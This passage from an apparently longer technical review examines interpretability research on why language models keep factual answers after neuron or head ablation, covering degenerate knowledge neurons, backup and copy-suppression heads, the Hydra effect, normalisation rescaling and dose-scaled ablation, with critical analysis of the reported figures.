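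Chen and colleagues searched two multilingual models, m-BERT and m-GPT, using facts in English and Chinese, and found degenerate pairs in both. The pairs were in much the same layers as knowledge neurons in general, mainly the last layers in m-BERT and the early, middle and last layers in m-GPT. A multilingual model might hold one copy of a fact for each language, so they also searched BERT and GPT-2, and found degenerate pairs there too.

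The paper's figures for suppression concern all knowledge neurons, not the degenerate pairs. For each intervention, Chen and colleagues divide the average change in probability for the fact in question by the average change for an unrelated fact. They then add the ratio for suppression to the ratio for amplification:

| Facts | Model | Neurons found by Dai's method | Neurons found by AMIG |
|---|---|---|---|
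| English | m-BERT | 3.944 | 4.035 |
| English | m-GPT | 5.207 | 5.603 |
| Chinese | m-BERT | 5.579 | 10.285 |
| Chinese | m-GPT | 5.439 | 7.859 |

A score of 2 would mean that the interventions changed unrelated facts as much as the intended one. If the two ratios were about equal, the English scores for AMIG mean that the intended fact changed two to three times as much as an unrelated one. This specificity is modest, and it doesn't show whether any two of the neurons can replace each other.

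A later test by the same group suggests that the pairs matter very little. *Cracking Factual Knowledge* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the 2025 paper, applied the pair method to GPT-2 and to LLaMA-2 with 7 billion parameters. Suppressing one neuron of a pair raised the probability of the correct answer by 0.8% in GPT-2 and 1.0% in LLaMA-2. Suppressing both lowered it by 0.9% in GPT-2 and 2.0% in LLaMA-2. Suppressing both did more harm than suppressing one, as expected if the two neurons hold the same fact, but a model that loses 2% of an answer's probability can still recall the fact. These pairs can't explain why suppressing knowledge neurons has so little effect, because suppressing both members of a pair has even less effect.

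### Checking facts with degenerate neurons

In 2023 Chen and colleagues offered a second kind of evidence. They reasoned that if several neurons hold a fact, the model's grasp of it should be firmer, and the activity of those neurons should help tell true statements from false ones. They made false statements by swapping a fact's answer for another from the same relation, for example Dar es Salaam instead of Dodoma as the capital of Tanzania. They split the queries for each relation into two parts and collected the degenerate neurons that recurred in the first part. In the second part, they classified a statement as true if the average activity of these neurons exceeded a threshold. For comparison, they asked each model directly whether the statements were true.

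They scored both methods with F1, which combines precision (the share of statements classed as true that are true) and recall (the share of true statements classed as true).

| Facts | Model | F1, direct judgement | F1, degenerate neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | m-BERT | 0.362 | 0.541 |
| English | m-GPT | 0.021 | 0.433 |
| Chinese | m-BERT | 0.020 | 0.654 |
| Chinese | m-GPT | 0.0004 | 0.669 |
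| English | BERT | 0.460 | 0.535 |
| English | GPT-2 | 0.021 | 0.415 |

The largest gain is 167,150%, but only because the baseline is almost zero, and that baseline is hard to explain. When m-GPT judged the Chinese facts directly, its recall was 1.000 and its precision was 0.0002. This is possible only if at most 0.02% of the test statements were true, but the procedure appears to supply one false answer for each true one. With equal numbers of each, calling every statement true would score 0.667, and only one of the six results for degenerate neurons reaches that level.

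The table also lacks a comparison with ordinary knowledge neurons, but the 2024 version includes one. With neurons collected by relation, as before, ordinary knowledge neurons scored 0.500 in GPT-2 and degenerate ones scored 0.508. In LLaMA-2 the scores were 0.468 and 0.502. The gap was somewhat wider when the researchers found the neurons using the correct answer to the fact they were checking. Ordinary neurons then scored 0.618 and degenerate ones 0.667 in GPT-2, and the scores in LLaMA-2 were 0.643 and 0.682. Most of the gain over direct judgement therefore comes from using knowledge neurons of any kind. The 2025 paper omits the fact-checking test.

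### Larger sets, grouped by their connections

By 2025 Chen and colleagues considered pairs too restrictive, because a fact may need more than two neurons working together. Their new definition divides a fact's knowledge neurons into sets $B_1, \dots, B_s$ of any size, and calls the whole collection $\mathcal{D}$ degenerate if

$$P(\mathcal{D}) \approx P(B_i) \quad \text{and} \quad P(\varnothing) \ll P(B_i) \quad \text{for every } i$$

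The model can recall the fact using any one of the sets, but can't recall it without at least one. This is a stronger claim than the 2023 definition, which was based only on losses.

They find the sets by grouping neurons according to connection strength, on the theory that tightly connected neurons tend to store knowledge jointly. The distance between two neurons in neighbouring layers is $|1/w|$, where $w$ is the weight that connects them. For neurons further apart, it is the length of the shortest path through other knowledge neurons. Two neurons in the same layer are infinitely far apart, because they cannot feed into each other.

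The method then gradually raises a distance threshold from zero, and neurons join a cluster when the threshold passes the distance between them. A cluster counts as stable if it forms early and lasts a long time before merging with anything else. Chen and colleagues keep a cluster if it lasts at least half as long as the longest-lasting one and if the correct answer has a probability of at least 0.3 when that cluster is active. They tried several values for both cut-offs and chose the ones they thought gave the most balanced or consistent results.

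The distance measure is rough for a transformer. Because every layer writes to the residual stream, a neuron in layer 5 can affect one in layer 20 without any knowledge neuron in between. The measure also ignores whether a connection is positive or negative, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, so a neuron that strongly inhibits another counts as close to it. But a poor distance measure could still produce useful groups, and the suppression test checks the groups independently.

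For that test, Chen and colleagues used TempLAMA, a collection of dated facts such as who coached a sports team in a given year. They suppressed some of a fact's sets, then all of them, and measured the relative fall in the correct answer's probability. The 2024 version gives these averages, among others:

| Number of sets | GPT-2, some suppressed | GPT-2, all suppressed | LLaMA-2, some suppressed | LLaMA-2, all suppressed |
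|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.9% | 53% | 2.8% | 15.6% |
| 3 | 8.6% | 44% | 4.3% | 19.1% |
| 4 | 12% | 92% | 6.4% | 37.4% |
| 5 | 11% | 53% | 8.4% | 49.9% |
| 6 | 3.1% | 32% | 9.8% | 29.6% |
| 8 | 0.6% | 1.3% | 7.8% | 50.1% |

Over all set counts, the average damage for GPT-2 was 9.3% with some sets suppressed and 55.6% with all of them suppressed, which is the best evidence for the explanation. When the neurons were grouped with K-means, a standard clustering method, the averages were 34.4% and 38.9%, so most of the damage came before the last group was suppressed. Not every way of grouping knowledge neurons, therefore, produces the jump at the end.

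The effect is also large enough to change an answer, at least in GPT-2. In the earlier example, Dublin has a probability of 0.60 and Cork 0.20. A fall of 9.3% leaves Dublin first at 0.54. A fall of 55.6% lowers it to 0.27, and if the other words share the gain in proportion to their probabilities, Cork rises to 0.37 and comes first. In LLaMA-2, when a fact has two sets, losing both would still leave Dublin first at 0.51.

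But suppressing all the sets often leaves about half of the answer's probability, and in LLaMA-2 sometimes more than 80%. This doesn't fit the second half of the definition, which requires the answer to become far less likely when this is done. Something other than these sets must still support the answer.

The percentages are also uncertain. Chen and colleagues define the fall as the lost probability divided by the starting probability, so it cannot exceed 100%. But the full results in the 2024 version include falls between 110% and 126%, such as 125.5% for twelve sets in LLaMA-2. Both versions also exclude facts with a change above 900%, which no fall could reach under that formula. Chen and colleagues must have computed something slightly different, so the contrast between partial and full suppression is more trustworthy than the exact figures.

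### How the 2025 paper scores the jump

The 2025 paper sums up the jump in a single score. For $n$ sets, let $\Delta_n$ be the fall when all are suppressed, and let $\mu$ and $\sigma$ be the mean and standard deviation of the falls when 1 to $n-1$ are suppressed. Then

$$\text{GCR} = \frac{|\Delta_n - \mu|}{\sigma}$$

The new method's generalized curvature ratio (GCR) averaged 26.82 on GPT-2, about three times the best alternative's 8.71. On LLaMA-2 its lead was small, at 11.63 against 10.50.

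With three sets, there are only two partial falls. If they are almost equal, $\sigma$ is close to zero and the score becomes very large even if the final jump is modest. With two sets, there is no standard deviation, so the score is the difference between the two falls in percentage points. An average over different numbers of sets therefore mixes two kinds of quantity. In the two-set case, where the meaning is clearest, the new method scored 12.80 on LLaMA-2, behind K-means (13.30) and hierarchical clustering (15.66).

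Chen and colleagues report that the differences between methods are highly significant. They base this on 34,963 entries, but the dataset has only 4,050 unique facts, many of which recur from year to year. Tom Brady's team, for example, appears for each of eleven years. If the test treats these entries as independent, it overstates the evidence.

### Spelling mistakes and new facts

The 2025 paper also links degenerate neurons to how well a model answers damaged prompts. If several sets hold a fact, a mistake in the prompt might disable one set but leave another working. Chen and colleagues first fine-tuned both models to store the facts, then replaced, added or deleted one element of each prompt. In the intact models, the correct answer was only slightly less probable on the damaged prompt than on the original. When they suppressed the degenerate neurons, it was roughly 30% to 50% less probable.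 Suppressing the same number of other knowledge neurons had a smaller effect.

In another test, they took damaged prompts that the model had answered correctly, suppressed its degenerate neurons, and counted how many answers became wrong. Accuracy fell more than it did with other knowledge neurons or random ones, but only by around 10 percentage points or less in their chart. So about nine in ten answers stayed correct even when they suppressed the neurons that supposedly back each other up. If those sets were the main reason why answers survive suppression, many more should have changed.

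In their last group of experiments, on learning, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned both models on altered facts and recorded which neurons changed most. These included more than 80% of the degenerate neurons, compared with 61% of knowledge neurons in GPT-2 and 52% in LLaMA-2. The researchers then fine-tuned only the degenerate neurons. Average accuracy over new facts, reworded new facts and old facts was 54.1% in GPT-2 and 63.8% in LLaMA-2, compared with 45.9% and 59.1% when they fine-tuned other knowledge neurons. Fine-tuning the whole model taught it the new facts slightly better but made it forget many old ones.

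These results suggest that the grouping selects neurons with some influence on factual answers. Some of the overlap is expected, because attribution favours neurons with large gradients and fine-tuning changes those neurons most. A neuron can also help the model learn a new fact without being able to replace another neuron that holds an old one.

### Whether the neurons back each other up or only add up

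The main difficulty with the threshold definition is that neurons' separate effects on a probability don't simply add together. The following example is in neither paper, and its numbers are invented. Suppose two neurons each add 2 to the logit of an answer that has a probability of 0.99. Suppressing one neuron doesn't affect the other, and no later component responds to the change.

| Suppressed | Log-odds of the answer | Probability | Loss |
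|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 4.60 | 0.990 | |
| One | 2.60 | 0.931 | 6 points |
| Both | 0.60 | 0.645 | 35 points |

With $T_{\text{low}}$ at 10 points and $T_{\text{high}}$ at 30, the search would label these neurons degenerate, although neither makes up for the loss of the other. Each suppression removes exactly 2 logits. The second lowers the answer's probability more only because the first has already moved it away from 100%.

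True backup looks different in log-odds. Suppose either neuron can supply all 4 logits alone. Suppressing one then costs nothing, and suppressing both costs 4. Writing $\Delta_A$, $\Delta_B$ and $\Delta_{AB}$ for the losses in log-odds, one can measure the interaction as

$$I = \Delta_{AB} - \Delta_A - \Delta_B$$

For the independent neurons, $I = 4 - 2 - 2 = 0$. For the backup pair, $I = 4 - 0 - 0 = 4$. A single ablation lowers the probability by 6 points in the first case and 0 in the second, and the joint ablation lowers it by 35 points in both. Both single losses are below 10 points, so a threshold of 10 points for the single loss can't separate the two cases.

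The objection applies mainly to confident answers. For two equal and independent neurons, suppressing both lowers the answer's probability by more than the sum of the single losses only if the probability is still above 0.5 after one is suppressed. If an answer starts at 0.30 and each neuron adds 1 logit, suppressing one lowers the probability to 0.14 and suppressing both lowers it to 0.05. The joint loss is 25 points, less than twice the single loss of 16. If the second suppression lowered such an answer's probability by more than the first did, that would be real evidence of backup.

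The same reasoning applies to the GPT-2 result for two sets, where suppressing one lowered the answer's probability by 7.9% and suppressing both lowered it by 53%. If the sets were equal and independent, the probability would have to start at about 0.99 to produce both figures. From a start of 0.90, two sets that each lowered it by 7.9% would together lower it by only about 20%. It seems unlikely that GPT-2 was 99% sure of so many facts about coaches and party chairs, so simple addition probably doesn't explain the whole jump. But neither version gives starting probabilities, and the problem with falls above 100% affects the figures used in this estimate.

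Neither paper measures the interaction in logits, which would settle the matter directly. They also don't repeat the degeneracy test on random pairs or random groupings of knowledge neurons, which would show how often a jump arises between neurons that have nothing special in common. The 2025 paper uses random neurons as a control in its tests of damaged prompts and fine-tuning, but its controls for degeneracy are other clustering methods.

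Even a positive interaction could have more than one cause, since different mechanisms would produce the same suppression pattern. Both sets might hold the fact, or a later component might compensate for losing either set but not both, much as backup attention heads take over from other heads.

### Sets that attribution cannot find

Both papers look for degenerate neurons only among neurons that attribution has already selected, and attribution tends to miss neurons that can replace each other. The attribution score reflects how much suppressing one neuron alone would lower the probability of the correct answer. Two fully interchangeable neurons would therefore both score about zero, and the search would never test them as a pair. AMIG uses a different reference value from Dai's method, but it also changes one neuron at a time while the others operate normally.

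The search can therefore find partial overlap more easily than perfect overlap, so in the 2023 method a neuron must score high enough to pass the attribution step, yet have so little effect when suppressed that it also passes the $T_{\text{low}}$ step. Some neurons do pass both, because the attribution threshold is relative to the highest score for the fact and can admit neurons with small effects. But these neurons may be a poor sample of those that could replace one another.

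Because of this limit, the explanation may be true to a greater extent than the experiments indicate. The probability that remains after all known sets are suppressed could come from further sets that scored near zero while the others were intact. Looking for them would require suppressing the known knowledge neurons and then running attribution again on the damaged model. Neurons that scored high only then would be candidates for a backup set.

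## The explanation that later layers compensate

A model could also keep its answer without storing the fact twice if later layers make up for part of what an ablation removes. Researchers can observe this self-repair by comparing each later component's direct effect on the answer with and without the ablation. They have done so mainly for attention heads and whole layers, so it is unclear whether the results hold for a handful of MLP neurons.

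### Backup heads in GPT-2 Small

The first known case of this compensation involved names in a sentence, not stored facts. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences that introduce two people, such as Mary and John, and then break off after "John gave a drink to". The right continuation is Mary, the name that occurs only once. The model ranks the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with an average lead of 3.56 logits.

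Three attention heads in layers 9 and 10 have the largest positive direct effects on this lead. Wang and colleagues call them name mover heads, because they attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. The researchers ablated them by replacing each head's output with its average over sentences from the same template that mention three unrelated names. This removes information about who is who but keeps the grammar. With all three heads ablated, the lead fell by only 5%, or about 0.18 logits.

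After the ablation, other heads supplied most of the lead. Wang and colleagues selected the eight with the largest direct effects and called them backup name mover heads. Four of them behave much like the original name movers. The other four vary, and two of those attend equally to both names and copy both. Two of the eight are in layer 9, the same layer as the earliest name movers, so the ablation cannot have changed what they compute. They count as backups only because their effect passed the selection threshold.

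Two other heads, in layers 10 and 11, normally lower the logit of the correct name. After the ablation, one lowered it less and the other began to raise it.

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explains what these negative heads do. If earlier layers predict a word that occurs in the text, the head attends back to that word and lowers its logit. After "All's fair in love and", for example, earlier layers predict a second "love", and suppressing it makes "war" more likely. When the name movers are ablated, the earlier layers predict "Mary" less strongly, so the negative heads attend to her name less and subtract less from its logit. McDougall and colleagues compared the contributions of all later heads before and after the ablation and attributed 39% of the self-repair to the two negative heads.

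The backup heads attend less to a name once a name mover has copied it, so without the name movers they attend to it more and copy it themselves. It isn't clear what they respond to. The output of most backup heads barely changed when McDougall and colleagues removed the obvious candidate, the residual stream direction that raises Mary's logit, from the signal reaching those heads.

### The Hydra effect

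In 2023, McGrath and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in factual recall. They tested a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family on 1,209 prompts from CounterFact, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played professionally. They ablated one whole attention or MLP layer at a time, at the last position of the prompt, and measured the logit of the token that the intact model ranked first. For most prompts and layers, this logit fell by less than the ablated layer's direct effect on it.

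When McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layer 18, for instance, the direct effect of attention layer 20 became much larger, while those of the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when someone cut one off. Several later MLP layers, which lowered the top token's logit in the intact model, lowered it less after the ablation.

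To measure the whole response, McGrath and colleagues added up the changes in all later direct effects. If $A_l$ and $F_l$ are the attention and MLP layers at depth $l$, and $L$ is the last layer, the compensatory effect of ablating attention layer $k$ is

$$\mathrm{CE}_k = \sum_{l=k+1}^{L} \Delta \mathrm{DE}(A_l) + \sum_{l=k}^{L} \Delta \mathrm{DE}(F_l)$$

where $\Delta \mathrm{DE}$ is a layer's direct effect in the ablated run minus its direct effect in the intact run. The second sum starts at $k$ because the MLP layer at each depth comes after the attention layer.

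Compensation depends on the depth of the ablated layer. Early layers have almost no direct effect, but ablating them does a lot of damage because later layers need their output. The last layers have a direct effect, but few or no layers follow them to compensate for its loss. In the layers between, the compensatory effect closely follows the lost direct effect. The relation is strongest at layer 23 of 32, where it accounts for 92% of the variance across prompts.

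That percentage measures how consistently later layers compensate, not how much of the loss they restore. If they always restored exactly a tenth of the loss, the regression would explain 100% of the variance. The slope of the regression line gives the share restored, and it is below one at every layer past layer 13, so compensation there is partial. McGrath and colleagues estimate that later layers restore about 70% of the logit lost at middle layers, where the effects are strongest.

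A repair of 70% can be enough to keep the answer from changing. In the earlier example, Dublin has a probability of 0.60 and Cork 0.20, a lead of 1.1 logits. Suppose ablation removes a layer that directly adds 2 logits to Dublin and none to other words. Without repair, Dublin would fall to 0.17 and Cork would come first with 0.42. If later layers restore 1.4 of the 2 logits, Dublin falls only to 0.45 and stays ahead of Cork, which rises to 0.27.

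The word "repair" covers two quite different situations, which McGrath and colleagues illustrate with a toy model of two components. The first component normally outputs $u$, and the model's output is the sum of both:

| Situation | First component | Second component | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure, intact | $u$ | $-u$ | 0 |
| Erasure, first ablated | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Backup, intact | $u$ | 0 | $u$ |
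| Backup, first ablated | 0 | $u$ | $u$ |

The first component has a direct effect of $u$ under both erasure and backup, and ablating it changes nothing in either case. This result accurately reflects the component's importance in the intact model under erasure, where it made no net contribution, but not under backup, where it made the entire contribution.

Chinchilla shows both backup and reduced erasure. At shallower depths, the response came more from attention layers, as one would expect of backup. By layer 23, almost all of it came from MLP layers that had been erasing part of the signal. So at layer 23, where compensation is most regular, later layers mostly stop subtracting and few new heads take over.

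These measurements cover only direct effects on the logits. An ablated layer may also have supplied information that later layers use, and McGrath and colleagues could not tell whether the compensating layers replace that information too.

### Single heads on ordinary text

Removing a whole layer is a drastic intervention, and factual prompts are a narrow kind of text. In 2024 Rushing and Nanda ablated one attention head at a time in models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families, including the 7-billion-parameter Llama. They used text from The Pile, the collection behind the Pythia models, with a million tokens for most of the models. For each token they measured the logit of the word that actually came next and defined

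$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta \text{logit} - \Delta \mathrm{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

The first term is the observed change in the logit, and the second is the change in the head's own direct effect. For component A in the earlier two-component example, the difference is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$. For a head that had been helping, a negative difference means later components got worse at the task, which Rushing and Nanda call downstream breakage.

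A typical head has a large direct effect on only a few tokens, so Rushing and Nanda averaged over the 2% of tokens where each head's effect was greatest. In all the models, the rest of the network partly compensated for ablating many of the individual heads in the later layers. The amount of compensation varied considerably between heads, and on average it was incomplete.

Repair varied far more from token to token than these averages suggest. Rushing and Nanda plotted 5,000 tokens for each of four heads in Pythia-410M. Two of the heads showed repair on average, but many tokens had little or none, and on others the repair exceeded the original loss, so the ablation raised the correct word's score. For the other two heads, direct effect and observed loss had no clear relation. The noise persisted with smaller ablations, although Rushing and Nanda had thought that in McGrath's results it might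 come from ablating whole layers. An average such as 70% is therefore a poor guide to how ablation will affect any particular answer. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single mechanism, and identified two that contribute to it.

### Rescaling by the final normalisation

Some of the repair occurred after ablating heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B. In this model, attention and MLP layers at the same depth read the same input, so no other head or neuron reads the output of those heads. Only the normalisation step before the logits can respond to the ablation.

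LayerNorm, the usual form of this step, divides the residual stream by a scale $S$ that is proportional to the stream's length. A head with a strong direct effect usually points in a similar direction to the rest of the stream, because other components are promoting the same word. Removing it shortens the stream, the scale falls to $S'$, and everything that remains is divided by a smaller number. If nothing else responds, the change in the logit is

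$$\Delta \text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta \mathrm{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

The first term, the repair, is a small percentage of a large number because it applies to the whole logit and not only to the head's share. If $S/S'$ is 1.02 and the correct word leads another by 10 logits, rescaling adds 0.2 to the lead. Rushing and Nanda consider a head's direct effect significant if it is above 1, so 0.2 is a noticeable fraction of what the ablation removed.

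Adding the original logit to both sides gives a simpler form:

$$\text{logit}_{\text{ablated}} = \frac{S}{S'}\left(\text{logit} + \Delta \mathrm{DE}_{\text{head}}\right)$$

Rescaling multiplies every word's logit by the same factor, apart from a constant that LayerNorm adds. It can therefore restore some of the top word's probability but cannot change which word is on top. If ablating the head puts Cork ahead of Dublin, rescaling increases Cork's lead. Rescaling may help explain why ablation lowers the answer's probability so little, but not why the top answer stays the same.

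On the tokens where one head in Pythia-160M mattered most, ablating it lowered the normalisation scale in 90.66% of cases with resample ablation, 98.75% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. Rushing and Nanda estimate that, across models, normalisation makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect.

Rushing and Nanda warn that this is only a rough figure. On tokens where a head does almost nothing, dividing by its direct effect gives enormous percentages, so they kept only the top 2% of tokens and limited each result to between 0% and 100%. An average of 30% could mean that normalisation restores 30% of the loss on every token, or that it restores more than the whole loss on 30% of tokens and nothing on the others. They say their data partly support the second reading. The share also seems to depend on the setting. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026)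 argue that compensating components already oppose the signal before any ablation, and they found that normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response they audited.

### Neurons that stop erasing

The other mechanism is a finer-grained version of the erasure that McGrath and colleagues found in MLP layers. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to a word's logit and a later neuron, reacting to the head's output, subtracts 0.7. Ablating the head removes its 1.0 but also stops the neuron from subtracting 0.7, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda call the neuron's change anti-erasure.

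One experiment tested this by removing an attention head just before the last MLP layer of Pythia-160M. On the tokens where that MLP layer compensated most for the loss, the single neuron that contributed most had in most cases been lowering the correct word's logit, and it lowered the logit less once the head was gone. The layer as a whole almost always raised the logit, so these neurons would not show up in a study of whole layers.

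A few neurons can account for a lot of the repair. When Rushing and Nanda ablated a head in layer 30 of Llama-7B, the most important neuron in the final MLP layer made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases, although the layer has 11,008 neurons. But the most important neurons vary by token. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the top ten on more than 16% of the tokens they examined. An experimenter therefore can't prevent the repair by ablating one fixed set of neurons along with the head.

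The largest contributions also don't fully describe the final layer's repair. When the head was ablated, roughly 40% of the layer's neurons shifted a little, some up and some down, and these shifts largely cancelled out. The top few neurons can therefore add up to more than the layer's total repair. Not all of these top neurons are erasing neurons, since in Llama-7B only the top one had a negative direct effect on average before the ablation.

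### Repair in larger models

The most detailed accounting so far returns to the task with Mary and John. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, ablated the heads that retrieve the correct name and split the response into three parts:

$$H = D - R - B - N$$

$D$ is the direct contribution that the ablation removes, and $H$ is how much the correct name's lead shrinks. $R$ is the release of copy suppression, or how much less the suppressing heads subtract after the ablation. $B$ is the net change in all the other heads and MLP layers, and $N$ is the effect of normalisation.

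When Gupta and colleagues ablated ten retrieval heads in GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, the rest of the model restored 0.97 logits. Other heads and MLP layers contributed 0.51 of this, suppressing heads contributed 0.32 by subtracting less, and normalisation contributed about 0.14. As more retrieval heads were ablated, the suppressing heads could soon add little more, because they subtracted only 0.41 logits in total in the intact model. With twenty or more heads ablated, the other heads and MLP layers contributed at least twice as much as the suppressing heads did.

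They then compared six Pythia models, adjusting the ablation in each one to remove about 0.8 logits. To check that the responses really protect the answer, they repeated the ablation while holding the responding heads at their intact output. Expressed as a share of the contribution removed, the correct name's lead fell by these amounts:

| Model | All heads free to respond | Backup heads held | Backup and suppressing heads held |
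|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | −8% | 10% | 91% |
| 1B | −28% | −16% | 103% |
| 1.4B | −4% | 50% | 66% |
| 2.8B | 54% | 148% | 199% |
| 6.9B | 68% | 81% | 109% |
| 12B | 68% | 103% | 120% |

A negative figure means the lead grew. The three smallest models more than made up for the loss, while the two largest lost about two thirds of what the ablation removed. When both groups of heads were held fixed, most or all of the loss returned in five of the six models, and more than half returned in the 1.4B model. This is stronger evidence than a change in direct effects, because it shows what happens to the answer when the heads don't respond.

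Much of the difference in compensation between the models comes from suppression. In the smallest model, the suppressing heads subtract about 1.1 logits from the correct name's lead before any damage, compared with 0.2 in the 12B model, so they can restore more of the lead by suppressing less. Backup heads still matter in the larger models. At 12B, preventing their response lowered the lead by about 0.30 logits, although the net change in the direct effects of all responding heads was only 0.07. Gupta and colleagues suggest that responses spread over many heads may partly cancel each other, but they haven't tested this.

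Pythia-6.9B made up for about a third of the loss here, but that isn't enough evidence to conclude that large models hardly repair themselves. Chinchilla, a model of similar size, made up for about 70% at its middle layers. The Chinchilla experiment used facts and ablated whole layers, while the Pythia one used names from the prompt and ablated selected heads. Gupta and colleagues found a similar trend in OPT, another family of models, but only on the same name task. Nobody seems to have measured how repair changes with model size for stored facts.

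### Why self-repair might exist

Models do not have components ablated in ordinary use, so it is surprising that they cope so well with ablation. Wang and colleagues suspected dropout, a training technique that switches off random activations so that a network learns not to depend on any one of them. GPT-2 was trained with dropout, but McGrath's Chinchilla model was not, and it still showed the Hydra effect. McDougall and colleagues also found weaker copy suppression in Pythia models trained without dropout. Dropout is therefore not necessary for self-repair, but it could still strengthen it, which neither result tests.

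McGrath and colleagues suggest that training without deliberate dropout may have a similar effect. If weight updates occasionally break a component, the performance of a model that can work without that component would drop less. They call this "natural dropout" and present it as a conjecture.

Alternatively, self-repair may be a by-product of the ablation itself, which can put a model into an internal state that no text would produce and that training has not prepared it for. Rushing and Nanda first assumed that self-repair served a purpose in the model, but then found that part of it was only arithmetic in the normalisation step. They suspect that more of it may have similarly mundane causes.

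Two recent results suggest that compensation is not only a reaction to an unusual input. One test in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* damages heads by rounding their weights to 4 bits instead of deleting them. In Pythia-410M, damaging ten heads reduced their direct contribution by 1.70 logits but the correct name's lead by only 0.54. The rounding was deliberately crude, so this was also unusual for the model, though less so than losing the heads. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) addresses the point more directly, in a vision model. It compares ablating a block with meaningless disturbances of the same size in the same place, and reports that compensation depends on what the block had computed, not on the size of the disturbance. It is not yet known whether the same is true of language models.

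A more ordinary explanation for suppressing heads is that they are useful in the intact model. McDougall and colleagues sampled cases where the head they studied in GPT-2 Small most reduced the model's prediction error, and 80% of them were copy suppression. A head that corrects excessive copying will automatically correct less when there is less copying. Gupta and colleagues see a possible sign of this in the Pythia models. In the four smaller models, the correct name's lead rises above its final value in the middle layers and then shrinks, while in the two larger ones it is highest at the end. Smaller models may overshoot and depend on later suppression to correct it. The overshoot and the suppression broadly rose and fell together during training, which is consistent with this idea but doesn't prove it.

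### The iterative inference hypothesis

Rushing and Nanda discuss a more general idea that could explain why backup heads can do another head's job. This is the iterative inference hypothesis, which McDougall and colleagues trace to 2017 research on other kinds of network. According to this hypothesis, each layer takes in a rough estimate of the final output and refines it. Several heads in different layers may be able to perform the same task, such as copying a name. The first to do so also leaves a signal that the task is done, and the others then do less. On this view, ablating the first head removes both its contribution and the signal, so the next capable head performs the task without any special backup mechanism.

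Some of the evidence is that predictions read from intermediate layers tend to approach the final answer gradually, and that a model without its last layer can still be fairly accurate. The name task provides more specific support. The backup heads also copy names in ordinary text without any ablation. When researchers gave these heads the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the backup heads began copying names in the original task too. However, this amounts to zeroing every layer in between, which is itself a severe ablation.

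Rushing and Nanda also took the output of a head in layer 21 of GPT-2 Medium, multiplied it by 1, 3 or 5, and added it to the head's input on a second run. The more they added, the smaller the head's direct effect became, as if the head did less when its task was already done. But other heads contributed more when given their own output, and some did a mixture of both, which the hypothesis doesn't obviously predict.

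Some evidence also counts against this explanation. Rushing and Nanda observed informally that two common types of head do not seem to get repaired: previous-token heads, which copy information from one token to the next, and induction heads, which use that information to continue a sequence that occurred earlier in the text. If any capable head could take over, these widely used functions should be among the best protected. Rushing and Nanda suggest that the functions may be so basic that the model has dedicated heads for them.

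Other tasks need several steps in a fixed order. Before GPT-2 Small can copy "Mary", earlier heads have to detect that "John" occurs twice, and another group has to pass this information to the name movers so that they don't copy "John". A later head cannot easily take over one of these steps, because the heads that need its result may already have run. Rushing and Nanda accept that many heads probably don't work iteratively. If so, the hypothesis can explain backup where researchers have found it, but it can't predict which components a model can do without.

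## Whether compensation is a reaction, and whether it reaches knowledge neurons

An ablation can show that later components change their output, but not whether they are reacting to a loss. A backup that switches on when an earlier component fails would look like repair, but so would a unit that always opposes the earlier component's signal and does so less when that signal is weaker. In an October 2026 preprint, Ahmad and colleagues argue that self-repair is the second kind of effect, with the opposition already present in the intact model.

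The difference matters for knowledge neurons because zeroing four of them removes very little from the residual stream. A backup that responds only to large losses might never switch on, whereas a unit that responds in proportion to the signal would offset the same share of a small loss as of a large one.

### The dose scale

Ahmad and colleagues varied the size of the disturbance instead of ablating once. They had four instruction-tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, classify statements as true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the answer, as when "Lisbon" replaces "Dublin" in a statement about Ireland's capital. They kept only the pairs in which a model classified both statements correctly, which left 478 to 598 pairs per model. They measured each answer as the logit of the right word ("true" or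 "false") minus the logit of the wrong one, averaged over several spellings.

In each model they identified one or two MLP neurons, the "core", that carry much of the verdict. Let $a$ be a core neuron's activation on the statement in the prompt and $a'$ its activation on the partner statement. With the midpoint $m = (a + a')/2$ and the contrast $\Delta = a' - a$, replacing the activation by a value $v$ gives a dose of

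$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

A dose of +1 leaves the neuron at its natural value, and −1 gives it the value it has on the opposite statement. At 0 its value is halfway between these two, so it carries no information about which statement the model has read.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a neuron has an activation of 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one:

| Replacement value | Dose on the true statement | Dose on the false statement |
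|---|---|---|
| 3 | +1 | −1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | +1 |
| 0 | −2 | +2 |

Zeroing this neuron on the true statement produces a stronger "false" signal than the false statement would, and zeroing it on the false statement exaggerates the correct signal. Zeroing removes the signal only if the two activations are equally far from zero, on opposite sides. The dose also changes from pair to pair. With activations of 3 on the true statement and 2.5 on the false one, zeroing the neuron on the true statement gives a dose of −11.

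Other ablations have the same problem. Mean ablation gives an average dose near 0 if half the reference statements are true and half are false, but Ahmad and colleagues found doses as large as 5.1 for pairs with little contrast. Resample ablation within the task gives a dose near −1 when the other prompt belongs to the opposite class. When it belongs to the same class, the dose is near +1 and changes almost nothing. Some of the variation between ablations that looks like noise may therefore come from uncontrolled doses. Zero is probably a less arbitrary replacement value for knowledge neurons because their average activation on unrelated text is close to zero, though the average for each individual neuron may not be.

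### Counterweights and relays

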